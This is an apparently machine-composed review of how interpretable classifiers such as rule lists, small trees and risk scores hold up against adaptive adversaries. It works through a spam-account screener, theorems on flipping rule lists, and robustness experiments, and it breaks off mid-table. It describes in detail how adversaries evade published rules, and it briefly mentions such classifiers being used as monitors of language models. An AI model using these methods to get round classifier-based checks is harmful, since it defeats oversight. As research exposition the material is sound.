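# Robustness and Faithfulness of Interpretable Classifiers Under Adaptive Adversaries

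## Readable classifiers and the adversaries they face

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applications into approve and decline, or user accounts into honest and abusive. An interpretable classifier is one small enough that a person can read and follow its whole decision rule. Such models are usually used in lending, criminal justice and health care, because someone has to answer for each decision in those fields. Engineers have also started to use small readable classifiers to monitor deployed language models. A loan officer can check a readable rule, but an applicant can also use it to try to get a different decision. Much of the research on these models therefore concerns whether they stay accurate when someone tries to defeat them. Researchers also study whether the reasons given for a decision match what the classifier actually did.

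### The models and a worked example

A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules with a default at the end. An input gets the prediction of the first rule whose condition it meets, or the default if it meets none. In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) write a list of K rules as the K conditions in order, the prediction attached to each, and the default. They also describe a rule list as a one-sided decision tree.

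In a full decision tree, both branches of a node can split again. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) defines a tree in which each internal node compares one feature with a threshold and sends the input left or right until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer.

A sparse linear model multiplies each feature by a coefficient, most of which are zero, then sums the products and compares the sum with a threshold. A risk score is a sparse linear model that adds small integer points for the conditions an input meets, so a person can compute it in their head. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri, 2021) gives a risk score that predicts whether a bank's client will open an account after a marketing call. The total starts at −7. It gains 4 points if the bank has called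 the client before, 4 if the employment variation rate is below −1, and 2 each for an age of 75 or more, a call in the first quarter and a successful previous call. A total above zero predicts yes, so meeting just the two 4-point conditions is enough, since it brings the total to +1.

For a smaller case, suppose that a messaging service screens its accounts like this:

1. If the account has a verified phone, allow it.
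2. Otherwise, if it sends more than 50 messages an hour, block it.
3. Default: allow.

The service tries the list on 100 accounts whose true nature it knows, 70 honest and 30 abusive.

| Account | Honest | Abusive | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified phone | 58 | 4 | allow (rule 1) |
| Unverified, more than 50 messages an hour | 4 | 24 | block (rule 2) |
| Unverified, 50 messages an hour or fewer | 8 | 2 | allow (default) |

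All 58 honest accounts with a verified phone are slow senders. The list makes ten mistakes. Rule 1 lets in four abusive accounts, the default lets in two more, and the list blocks four honest accounts. Its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs that it classifies correctly, is 90%.

A tree with three leaves can make the same decisions. So can a risk score that gives one point for lacking a verified phone and one for exceeding 50 messages an hour, and blocks at two points.

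### Why researchers count parts

The usual argument for small models rests on simulatability, which *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) describes as a person's ability to work through every calculation from the input and the model's parameters in reasonable time. The essay calls "reasonable" subjective. It also distinguishes a model's total size from the length of one computation, since a tree may have hundreds of nodes while a single input passes through only a few. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) gives rule lists as a standard example of a model that people can easily simulate.

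An algorithm can also count and minimise size without human subjects, which probably explains much of the measure's popularity. *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (2014) counts coefficients in linear models, leaves in trees and rules in rule-based models. This measures how much someone has to read, which can vary between forms of the same classifier. The account screener has size two as a rule list or a risk score and size three as a tree, though it makes the same decisions in each form. The gap can be much larger. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that a risk score is equivalent to a tree that repeats the same test at every node of a level, so their five-condition bank score would have 32 leaves if written out in full as a tree.

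The number of components is a rough measure even of how much a reviewer has to read. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares its own method, which needs about 120 components on average, with RuleFit, which extracts rules from trees and ends up with a similar number. RuleFit's rules typically join three or four conditions each, so a reviewer has more to read per rule, which the component count does not reflect. An earlier paper on point-based models, *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification* (2013), had already warned that complexity measures are not interpretability measures, even where they overlap.

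Experiments with people only partly support using size as a measure of interpretability. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) reviews the evidence and describes it as limited and conflicting. One study of decision trees found a clear relation between complexity and interpretability, but experts in another felt that some explanations were too short to match their experience. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) asked people to predict a system's response, verify a suggested one, and judge whether it would still be correct after a change to the input. The study varied the explanation's length, number of new concepts and repetition of terms, and found effects that were consistent across tasks and domains.

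Among short models, form seems to matter more to readers than the number of parts. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), participants read four compact versions of loan and fraud models, and between 92% and 100% of responses correctly identified how a stated condition affected the prediction. Preferences differed by profession. Finance and risk staff chose a "directional" rule in 57% of assessments and point-based forms in 29%, whereas AI researchers chose point-based forms in 72% and the directional rule in 18%. Size is therefore best treated as a rough precondition for readability. A model with thousands of leaves is too large to read, but below a few dozen parts, the count is not very informative about how readable a model is.

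### What an adversary knows, changes and wants

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on predictive models by the attacker's knowledge, capabilities and goals. In a white-box attack, the adversary knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model. In a black-box attack, the adversary has little or no knowledge of the system but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. In a grey-box attack, the adversary has partial knowledge, such as the type of model but not its parameters.

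For small models, the differences between these levels of knowledge tend to disappear. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) describes how to recover a rule that requires several yes/no features to be present at once. The adversary starts from an input with all n features present, which the rule must accept, and removes one feature at a time. Each removal that changes the answer exposes one condition, and after n queries the adversary has the whole rule. The account screener is no harder to recover. Someone who guesses that it looks at message rates can open unverified test accounts and bisect. About ten queries will find any threshold between zero and a thousand, including the screener's threshold of 50.

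A service that publishes its rule list gives every reader white-box access to the model without any effort on their part, though the training data may stay private. A developer who plans to publish a readable model should therefore assume a fully informed adversary from the start.

Adversaries also differ in what they can change. NIST lists control of the training data, its labels, the model's parameters, the source code and the inputs at the time of use, along with query access. A spammer controls a message rate and perhaps a phone number. An insider who marks abusive accounts as honest in the training data can change the classifier's rule. The list omits tampering with the explanation, which matters a good deal for models that people are supposed to understand. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that it is possible to fool a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces for a model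 that is not itself readable.

Attackers' goals also vary, and NIST groups them into disrupting the service, forcing wrong predictions and extracting private information. But many people who work around a classifier only want a favourable decision and would not think of themselves as attackers. Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2018), in *TIP*, repeat an example from credit scoring, where borrowers can improve their scores by asking for higher credit limits. Researchers call this setting strategic classification, in which people change their features, at some cost, to get the decision they want.

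### What "adaptive" adds

A fixed attack is one that someone designed before seeing the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the adversary constructs after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence and constrained only by the agreed limits on what may change. If the defender then modifies the defence, the adversary can design another attack in response.

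The same paper recommends a stricter score, which counts an input as defended only if every attack fails on it. Suppose two attacks each succeed on ten of 100 inputs, with no overlap. Scored against either attack alone, the defence gets 90%. Under the stricter method it gets 80%, because a real adversary would use whichever attack works on each input.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen published defences for neural networks. Almost all of the original papers had tested against some kind of adaptive attack, but the team circumvented all thirteen defences with well-known tools. Often the original evaluators had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each defence needs its own.

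Many attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input most increases the error. Some defences scramble the gradient, and evaluators often mistake the attack's failure for robustness. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that the harmful inputs still exist, but the attack can no longer find them. A rule list has no useful gradient, because its output stays constant except where it jumps. A standard gradient attack would therefore fail against the account screener, but that would not be evidence of robustness, since an adversary can read the conditions.

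### Stability, robustness and robust accuracy

Calzavara and colleagues describe an attacker as a function A that takes an input x and returns A(x), the set of all altered versions of x the attacker could submit. A(x) usually contains every input within a perturbation budget k, which limits how far the attacker may move x. For continuous features, k may limit the largest change in any one feature. For yes/no features, it normally limits the number of features that change, known as the Hamming distance.

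A classifier g is stable on x if g(z) = g(x) for every z in A(x), so that no permitted change alters the answer. It is robust on x if it is stable on x and g(x) is correct. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the classifier is robust. Because the adversary can always leave the input unchanged, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. For the account screener, it can be at most 90%. Moshkovitz and colleagues use "robust" for what Calzavara and colleagues call "stable", and they call robust accuracy "astuteness".

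Stability alone has little value. Calzavara and colleagues describe a classifier that returns the same class for every input, so no adversary can change its answer, but it has no predictive power. Also requiring correct answers is meant to exclude such models, but it only partly does. On the 100 accounts, a rule that always allows has 70% clean and robust accuracy under any budget, even though it lets in all 30 abusive accounts. Reports of robust accuracy should therefore include the score of the best constant answer, and error counts for each class also help.

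### The original label or the true one

Both definitions leave open what the correct answer is once the input has changed. Suppose a spammer cuts back from 400 messages an hour to five. Allowing the account is a mistake if "abusive" describes its owner, but may now be right if the word describes the account's conduct.

Diochnos and colleagues sort the literature by how it defines a successful attack. An attack may count as successful when the prediction differs from the earlier prediction, from the true label of the original input, or from the true label of the altered input. The three standards agree if the classifier labels the original input correctly and no permitted change alters the true label, which is a fair assumption for a photograph with a little faint noise. For yes/no features, they can give very different results. Suppose a rule requires 20 features to be present, the true rule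 requires only four, and inputs are drawn uniformly at random. Their theorems show that an adversary must flip about ten features on average to change the prediction but at most five to reach an input on which the rule is wrong, so the first standard makes the rule look about twice as robust as it is.

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, call the original-label standard "constant in the ball" and the true-label standard "exact in the ball", where the ball is the region within the budget. Even a perfect classifier can fail under the original-label standard. If the correct label depends on whether a certain set of bits contains an odd number of ones, flipping one of those bits changes the correct label, so a classifier that is always correct fails on every input. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that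 in the extreme case, where the budget covers the whole input space, the best classifier by the original-label standard is a constant one, whereas the correct rule is still best by the true-label standard.

The true-label standard is also hard to meet. Gourdeau and colleagues consider data in which two features always agree and the label equals one of them, so no amount of data can show which one. A learner that picks either feature makes no errors on unaltered inputs. But when an adversary flips one feature, the two possible labeling rules disagree, and under at least one of them the learner has a robust error of one half or more.

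The original-label standard is more widely used, but Diochnos and colleagues and Gourdeau and colleagues argue for the true-label standard. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) adopts the true-label standard because many of the inputs in its learning problems lie close to the decision boundary. Experimenters can seldom use this standard because they usually have no labels for altered inputs, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes. Hsu and colleagues use the original label for that reason, and the definitions in Calzavara and colleagues and in Moshkovitz and colleagues effectively do the same. The original-label standard works well enough for account screening, because a spammer who buys a phone number is still a spammer. It fits lending less well, because an applicant who pays off a debt may actually have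 become a better credit risk.

### Readable, robust and faithful

Readability and robustness need separate evidence, though people often treat a readable model as a trustworthy one. Readability is about how easily a person can understand the written model, while robustness is about how the model's answers hold up under a stated adversary and budget. Dhurandhar and colleagues accordingly add robustness to their definition of interpretability as an independent requirement with its own parameter. Small models can easily be readable without being robust; Hsu and colleagues prove that short rule lists are fragile under fairly ordinary conditions.

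Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the classifier does. Suppose a service allows every account but tells each user with a verified phone that they were allowed because of it. That explanation is false, even though the classifier is readable and perfectly stable.

An interpretable classifier can serve as its own explanation, and an explanation that consists of the whole model cannot be unfaithful to it. But users usually get only a reason for one decision, which can mislead even when it is copied straight from the rule. For example, Rule 1 allowed one of the 58 honest accounts with a verified phone, so "allowed because the phone is verified" correctly names the rule that decided. The owner may well conclude that the service would have blocked the account without a verified phone, but the default would have allowed it anyway because the account is a slow sender.

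An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features that guarantees a decision. Finding one takes a few seconds with two rules, but *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) reports that the problem is NP-hard for decision lists in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The paper considers the task generally beyond a human decision-maker. Someone may therefore follow every line of a long rule list and still be unable to say which facts about a case determined the decision.

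## Why short rule lists and small trees are easy to flip

Making a classifier readable mostly fails to make it harder to fool when it works on a short table of facts about a person or an account. In *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, Pan and Zhang (2021) describe robustness as a byproduct of interpretability in image classifiers. They argue that a readable classifier's reasons make sense to people, who are not easily fooled. This argument has some support for images.

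### The argument from readability

Pan and Zhang argue that a model should be hard to fool if it relies on features a person would recognise, such as the strokes of a handwritten digit. They reason that people identify strokes correctly even in an image altered to fool a machine, and that slight changes to some pixels can hardly change such features.

Small edits can change meaningful features in the account screener because it takes those features as direct inputs. A spammer who wants a lower message rate can send fewer messages, and the published rule gives the exact rate to aim for. In an image, the adversary controls only pixels, and a meaningful feature such as a stroke is a pattern across many of them. The altered image usually must also look the same to a person, whereas a spammer can evade the screener with an obvious change, such as verifying a phone.

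Even for images, the evidence is modest. Pan and Zhang trained small neural networks layer by layer and asked a user to keep the units that seemed to respond to something meaningful. On handwritten digits, a standard gradient attack of strength 0.2 left their network with 39.2% accuracy, compared with 26.5% for the same network trained normally. But a network trained only to use few features, with no user involved, reached 35.5%, so most of the gain came from sparsity. On coloured digits, their network reached 32.1% at strength 0.1, compared with 8.8% for the normal one, but both fell below 4% at strength 0.2. One likely reason is that the user judged the units on ordinary images, and a unit that picks out vertical strokes in those can still respond wrongly to an altered image.

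### Attacking the account screener

The screener blocks only unverified accounts that send more than 50 messages an hour. Here, one change means gaining or losing verification, or crossing the 50-message threshold in either direction. The table shows how many accounts in each group the screener still classifies correctly.

| Accounts | Total | No changes | One change, abusers only | One change, any account | Two changes, any account |
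|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, verified | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| Abusive, verified | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, unverified, fast | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Abusive, unverified, fast | 24 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, unverified, slow | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Abusive, unverified, slow | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 90 | 66 | 58 | 0 |

If only abusers adapt, each of the 24 blocked abusers can get through by either verifying a phone or slowing down. Accuracy then falls from 90% to 66%. The screener now catches no abusers but still blocks four honest accounts, so allowing everyone would be more accurate, at 70%.

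If any account may change one feature, the eight honest accounts that are slow and unverified also fail the test, because the screener would block them if they sped up. The 58 verified accounts pass, because the default allows any that lose their verification and rule 1 still allows any that speed up. Robust accuracy is therefore 58%. With two changes, a verified account can both lose its verification and speed up. The screener then blocks it, and robust accuracy drops to 0%.

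The relevant count depends on who has a reason to change their inputs. Vos and Verwer (2020) point out in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* that earlier work assumed both benign and malicious users try to evade the model, and they let the developer choose which classes attack. Honest users seldom try to get themselves blocked, so 66% is probably the more realistic figure for a messaging service. The 58% and 0% figures cover changes for any reason, including errors in the recorded data.

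### A theorem about rule lists

Other rule lists share the screener's weakness. Hsu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the damage for a broad class of them. In this class, features and labels are yes/no, coded as 1 and 0. The first rule predicts 0, and every rule predicts the majority label among the inputs it catches. Each condition joins at most l tests on single features. Rule I is the first rule that predicts 1, and at least one possible input reaches it.

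Under these assumptions, an adversary who may flip l + I − 1 features can force an error on every input that gets past the first I − 1 rules. The proof treats the two labels separately:

1. If the correct label is 1, the adversary makes the first rule's condition true. This takes at most l flips, and the list then predicts 0.
2. If the correct label is 0, the adversary wants rule I to catch the input. Making its condition true takes at most l flips. The adversary must also make sure that none of the I − 1 earlier rules applies, which takes at most one flip for each.

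The assumption that some input reaches rule I ensures that the adversary can make these flips without triggering an earlier rule. That input satisfies rule I and fails every earlier condition, so the adversary can copy the necessary values from it.

When every condition is a single test (l = 1), one flip is enough no matter how far down the list rule I is. The flip that satisfies rule I cannot trigger an earlier rule, because an earlier rule with the same test would already catch every input that satisfies rule I. A list of 20 single-test rules is therefore no safer by this measure than a list of two.

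Let n be the number of inputs, n₊ the number whose label is 1, and n̄₊ the number of those that the first I − 1 rules catch. Hsu and colleagues show that the attack raises the error rate by at least

(n₊ − n̄₊) / n.

For the screener, let 1 stand for abusive. Each condition is a single test and rule 2 is the first to block, so l = 1 and I = 2, and one flip is enough. Rule 1 lets in four of the 30 abusive accounts, so the bound is (30 − 4)/100, or 26 percentage points. The actual increase is 32 points, from 10% to 42%. The bound leaves out the other six points, which arise because the default catches eight honest accounts and two abusive ones.

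Some copies of the theorem have n rather than n₊ at the start of the numerator. That version cannot be right, because it would add 96 points to the screener's error rate, which starts at 10% and can rise by at most 90 points. The appendix proof yields n₊, which also fits Hsu and colleagues' remark that the gap grows with the number of positive inputs.

The bound implies that, at this budget, no rule list that meets the assumptions can have higher robust accuracy than a model that always predicts 0. The early rules predict 0, so the n̄₊ positives they catch are already errors. Adding these to the guaranteed increase in error gives a total error under attack of at least n₊/n, which is the constant model's error rate. Hsu and colleagues note that a list can have low robust error only if its ordinary error is low and one class is much larger than the other.

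The result is less alarming for lists with longer conditions. If each rule joins three tests and the fourth rule is the first to predict 1, the guarantee applies only when the adversary can flip at least six features, which would change much of a short record. The theorem also assumes the adversary can flip any feature, but in practice some features are much harder to change than others.

### Why trees and linear scores have the same weakness

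A decision tree tests every input at the root first. Changing the result of that test sends the input into a different subtree, which skips all the tests on the old branch. In the tree version of the screener, the root tests whether the phone is verified, and the verified branch leads straight to "allow". An abuser who sends 400 messages an hour can verify a phone and continue at the same rate, because the tree then allows them without checking the rate.

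*Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) uses this structure in an attack that it describes as the first of its kind for decision trees. The attacker starts from the leaf that the input reaches, looks for a nearby leaf with a different answer, and changes the input to meet the conditions on the path between them. An input reaches a leaf by satisfying the conditions on the path to it, so the number of changed features is at most the tree's depth. A tree of depth four, which is easy to follow because its paths are short, therefore never requires more than four changed features, even if each input has hundreds.

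Hsu and colleagues tested small trees on three datasets: rearrest (COMPAS), credit default and loan repayment (FICO). They converted all features to yes/no form, collected the trees of depth four or less that scored within 0.01 of the best, and attacked each tree separately by flipping one feature per row. Accuracy fell by at least 60 percentage points for every tree except one on the credit data, where the attack failed.

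Those numbers probably overstate what a real person could do, because a yes/no feature made from a number hides how large a change each flip requires. Going from 51 messages an hour to 50 counts the same as going from 400 to five. To address the fragility of single trees, Hsu and colleagues keep many near-best models and switch between them after an attack.

A linear model is easy to flip on inputs near its decision boundary. If the model classifies an input x by the sign of w·x + b, the straight-line distance from x to the boundary is |w·x + b| divided by the length of w. An adversary whose budget exceeds that distance can push the input across. Hsu and colleagues note that linear models are therefore vulnerable wherever much of the data is not well separated.

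In a risk score, points show how far an account is from a different decision. In the screener's scoring form, all 24 blocked abusers have exactly the two points needed for a block, so losing either point unblocks them. The honest verified accounts have no points, so blocking one takes two changes.

Sparsity can make a linear model easier to attack because it concentrates the decision in a few large weights. An adversary who wants to change as few features as possible starts with the features that carry them. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, explain why evenly sized weights resist this kind of attack better. The matching defence penalises the largest weight during training. This pushes the weights towards the same small size, so each change has less effect, but it also leaves few weights at zero.

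They tested this on spam, with 200 words as features, and on malicious PDF files, with counts of 114 keywords. The classifier trained with a penalty on its largest weight lost accuracy most slowly as the attacker changed more features. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) used the same penalty on an Android malware detector and also found that it improved security. The defence removes the zeros that keep a sparse score short, so a developer faces a direct conflict between a short model and a secure one. Demontis and colleagues propose a compromise penalty that keeps many of the zeros but gives up some security.

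### Early experiments on ordinary and boosted trees

In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested the related belief that trees are more robust than neural networks, which might seem plausible because trees change their answers in jumps rather than smoothly and people can sometimes read them. They attacked single trees and boosted ensembles, which add up the outputs of many trees and are usually too large to read.

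They scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1 and attacked only the examples that a model had classified correctly. Each attack continued until it succeeded, so the success rate was always 100%, and the useful measure is how large a change the attacker needed. The models in the table had no special training against attacks. The last column gives the average smallest change that flipped a model's answer, found by an exact but slow search. The size of a change is the largest shift in any one feature.

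| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | Average smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | single tree | 94.2% | 0.173 |
| Breast cancer | 4 boosted trees | 96.4% | 0.201 |
| Diabetes | single tree | 74.7% | 0.060 |
| Diabetes | 20 boosted trees | 77.3% | 0.047 |
| Ionosphere | single tree | 92.9% | 0.096 |
| cod-rna | 80 boosted trees | 96.5% | 0.034 |
| ijcnn1 | 60 boosted trees | 98.0% | 0.031 |
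| Handwritten 2 or 6 | 1,000 boosted trees | 99.8% | 0.064 |

A change of 0.060 is 6% of a feature's range. If a measurement ran from 0 to 200, the attacker would need to shift it by 12. The single trees, which were at most five levels deep, were not clearly more or less fragile than the ensembles. They needed a larger change than the ensembles on diabetes and a smaller one on breast cancer. The small datasets had about 100 test examples or fewer each, so differences of that size are weak evidence. The experiments support the narrower claim that neither being small nor having many trees protects a model that was not trained to resist attack.

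Apparent robustness depended heavily on the attack used. On the diabetes tree, the 2016 leaf-to-leaf attack needed an average change of 0.206, more than three times the true minimum, so using that attack alone would have made the tree look far more robust than it was.

Ordinary training partly explains the fragility. The usual algorithms choose each split by how well it separates the classes, regardless of how close the data lie to the threshold. In an example by Chen and colleagues with ten data points, the best split classifies eight correctly, but none once each point can move a short distance. Their own training method accounts for these movements, and it increased the change needed to flip a prediction on every dataset they tried.

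### When some features are hard to change

Defenders of small models can fairly object that these attacks treat all features alike. An applicant can pay off a credit card but cannot change their age. In the PDF experiments by Demontis and colleagues, the simulated attacker could only increase keyword counts, because keywords are easy to add to a malicious file but hard to remove without breaking it. Vos and Verwer's training method lets the developer account for such limits by setting a maximum change or a permitted direction for each feature.

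Suppose nobody can change whether an account's phone is verified. The 58 honest verified accounts are then safe under any budget, because rule 1 allows them at any message rate. Robust accuracy with two changes rises from 0% to 58%. But it stays at 58% with one change and at 66% if only abusers adapt, because all 24 blocked abusers can still lower their message rate.

Holding the message rate fixed instead would give 66% in each case. The eight slow, unverified honest accounts could no longer cross the limit, but the 24 abusers could all verify a phone. Only holding both features fixed restores the original 90%. Rule 2 blocks an account only if it is both unverified and fast, so an abuser can escape by changing whichever is easier. To protect a rule like this, the service has to make all of its conditions hard to change.

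Still, accuracy understates what the service gains when abusers can't change the phone feature. An abuser who was sending 400 messages an hour has to drop to 50, which cuts the volume of spam by seven-eighths. If the abuser can verify a phone, they can keep sending at the same rate for the price of a number.

That price is often very low. A University of Cambridge study published in December 2025 examined the market in text-message verifications for fake accounts. *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (Reuters, 2025) reports that throwaway numbers typically cost less than 30 US cents each, and *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a 'thriving underground market', study finds* (Min, 2025) gives a lowest price of 8 cents. At 30 cents each, all 24 blocked abusers could get past the screener for $7.20. The University of Cambridge reports that verification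 is almost as cheap for the US and UK as for Russia, while SIM costs and photo-ID rules keep prices high in Japan and Australia. Treating the phone as fixed is more reasonable in those two countries, although a spammer there could still get through by slowing to 50 messages an hour.

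## When a model can be small, accurate and robust at once

Whether a small model can withstand attack depends partly on the data. If abusive accounts differ greatly from honest ones, a modest change cannot make one look like the other, and a short rule may be enough to tell them apart. Researchers have worked out how much the classes must differ for this to work and how many examples a developer needs to learn such a rule.

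### Separated data

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call a dataset r-separated if any two examples with different labels are at least 2r apart. Distance is usually the largest difference in any one feature. If two examples with different labels are closer than 2r, an adversary with budget r can turn both into the same input, so no classifier can be robust on both. Such pairs limit the robust accuracy of every model.

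On r-separated data, some classifier labels every example correctly, even after any change smaller than r. Yang and colleagues construct one that assigns each input to the class with the nearest example. An unaltered example is at distance zero from its own class and at least 2r from the other, so after a change smaller than r it is still closer to its own.

"A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness" measured how far apart images with different labels are in four image collections. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, any two training images with different labels differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Attacks in experiments usually change each value by at most 0.031. The paper concludes that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict on such data, but notes that standard image collections are quite clean. Its classifier compares each input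 with every known example, so nobody could read it as a rule.

### Why separation does not guarantee a readable tree

Moshkovitz and colleagues ask whether separated data also have a small, accurate decision tree. They first show that this is guaranteed only if the features have a limited range. In their counterexample, groups of four points lie along a diagonal, with two points of each class in every group. A straight line separates the classes perfectly, but a tree tests one feature at a time, and each threshold can split only about one group. On n such points, a tree of size s classifies at most n/2 + 4s correctly. A tree of size 25 would therefore get at most 60% of 1,000 points right, and its accuracy would approach 50% as more groups were added.

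If all d features lie between −1 and 1 and the data are r-separated, a decision tree of depth at most 6d/r can classify every training example correctly. The proof places evenly spaced thresholds, less than 2r apart, along every feature. Two examples with opposite labels differ by at least 2r in some feature, so at least one threshold falls between them. A tree that tests every threshold therefore never puts examples with opposite labels in the same leaf.

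This depth does not depend on the number of examples, but it can be far too large for a reader to follow. Suppose there are ten features and r = 0.5, so that examples with opposite labels differ by at least half the full range of some feature. The bound then allows a depth of 120. The construction in the proof uses five thresholds per feature here, so one decision can still take up to 50 comparisons. The number of leaves also grows exponentially with the number of features.

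Moshkovitz and colleagues use parity data to show that no construction can avoid this growth in general. Each of the d features is −1 or 1, and the label records whether the number of 1s is odd. Examples with opposite labels differ by 2 in at least one feature, which is the widest separation possible in this range. But even after a tree has tested all the features except one, the remaining examples are evenly split between the labels, because the last feature still decides the label. Only leaves that have tested every feature do better than chance. A tree with accuracy 0.5 + γ must therefore have a size of at least γ2^d. With 20 features, 60% accuracy requires a tree of more than 100,000 nodes. The parity rule fits in one sentence, so this limit applies to trees and not to readable rules in general.

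Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, study when a shallow tree can approximate a given classifier. They prove that only three cases are possible for a fixed set of simple tests:

- Trees built from those tests cannot approximate the classifier to every desired accuracy.
- They can, but no limit on their depth holds for every distribution of the data.
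- One fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every desired accuracy.

A gap between the classes can determine which case applies. In one of Bressan and colleagues' examples, the classifier decides whether a point lies inside a ball, and each node of the tree tests which side of a flat surface the point is on. They expect the tree to need more depth as the data get closer to the ball's surface. If no data lie in a thin shell around the ball, a many-sided solid can fit between the two classes, and testing a point against each of its faces gives a tree of fixed depth, which depends on the number of features and the thickness of the shell.

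### A straight boundary with a margin

Moshkovitz and colleagues get much smaller models by making a stronger assumption. They assume that each feature can be given a weight, with the absolute weights adding up to 1, so that the weighted sum is at least a margin γ for every positive example and at most −γ for every negative one.

With a margin, at least one feature must carry some signal. The argument is simplest for features that are either −1 or 1:

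1. Reverse features where necessary so that no weight is negative.
2. For each example, the features that agree with the label must outweigh those that disagree by at least γ.
3. Because the weights add up to 1, the agreeing features have at least (1 + γ)/2 of the total weight.
4. This holds for every example, so the weighted average accuracy of the features is also at least (1 + γ)/2, and some feature must be at least as accurate as the average.

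With a margin of γ = 0.2, some feature predicts at least 60% of the labels correctly by itself. Almost the same guarantee holds for numerical features with a suitable threshold. Parity data have no such margin, because each feature matches the label exactly half the time. The most accurate feature does not necessarily have the largest weight, and a feature with zero weight may predict every label correctly.

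Boosting combines many weakly accurate tests into an accurate model. Moshkovitz and colleagues show that CART, a standard method for growing trees, works as a form of boosting on such data. It reaches error ε with a tree of size 1/ε^O(1/γ²), regardless of the number of features. But a small change to the feature tested at the root can still flip such a tree's prediction, so they designed BBM-RS, which builds a risk score with an older algorithm, boost-by-majority. In each round, the algorithm reweights the examples and adds the threshold test that does best on them. The finished model takes a majority vote of the tests. The bank score in the opening section came from BBM-RS, and a client needs more than half of its 14 points for a "yes".

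The risk score needs on the order of (1/γ²) log(1/ε) conditions. For γ = 0.2 and an error rate of 10%, that is about 58, ignoring the constant, compared with 10^25 for the CART tree. Real models are usually far smaller than these upper bounds, but the bounds show how much smaller a vote of simple tests can be than a tree.

### How shifted training data make the score robust

BBM-RS gets its robustness from a fixed shift in the training data, which Moshkovitz and colleagues call noise. Before training, the algorithm lowers every feature of each positive example by τ and raises every feature of each negative example by τ. According to their summary of the work, this moves each example a little closer to the decision boundary.

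Every condition in the score has the form "this feature is at least θ" and adds points when met, so raising a feature cannot lower the total. Suppose the score correctly accepts a positive example after the shift. An adversary who can change each feature of the original example by at most τ cannot push any of them below its shifted value. The total is therefore at least as high as for the shifted example, so the score still accepts. The same reasoning applies to negative examples, with the directions reversed.

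Suppose the only feature is messages sent per hour, and every abuser sends at least 80 while every honest user sends at most 40. With a shift of 15, the algorithm trains as if the slowest abuser sent 65 and the fastest honest user sent 55. Any threshold between 55 and 65 still works if each account changes its rate by up to 15, but it fails against an abuser who slows from 80 to 40.

If the original margin is γ, a shift of γ/2 leaves a margin of at least γ/2, because the weights add up to 1. The algorithm can then learn a score that is accurate under any change of up to γ/2 in each feature. This score can be longer, because halving the margin quadruples 1/γ² and therefore the bound on the number of conditions.

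### Experiments on 13 datasets

Moshkovitz and colleagues tested how well these assumptions fit 13 standard datasets, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1. Eight datasets were already r-separated for some very small r. They had to remove 3% to 32% of the examples from each of the other five to make them separated. The worst case was the COMPAS rearrest data, in which 852 people had identical features. Of these, 542 reoffended within two years and 310 did not, so any classifier that uses only those features must be wrong about at least 310 of them.

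Finding the smallest number of examples to remove to make a dataset linearly separable is NP-hard, so the team estimated it from the training errors of linear classifiers. The estimate was zero for the mushroom data and 35% of the examples for COMPAS. On average, linear separation required removing about 7% more of the data than r-separation did.

The margins that remained were often tiny. Only four datasets had a margin above 0.1, and each of those had lost at least 10% of its examples. Removing 6% of the emails from the spam data left a margin of 0.000002. At that margin, the theory guarantees robustness only to changes of a millionth of a feature's range, and 1/γ² is 250 billion. The guarantee therefore explains little of any success on the spam data.

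The team then ran BBM-RS on the full datasets and compared it with ordinary decision trees, the robust trees of Chen and colleagues, and LCPA, which learns short risk scores but is not designed to make them robust. They used a shift of 0.05 and repeated each test on ten random splits of the data. The table gives averages for three datasets. Size is the number of internal nodes in a tree or conditions in a score. The last column gives the smallest change that flipped a correct prediction, on average.

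| Dataset | Method | Size | Clean accuracy | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
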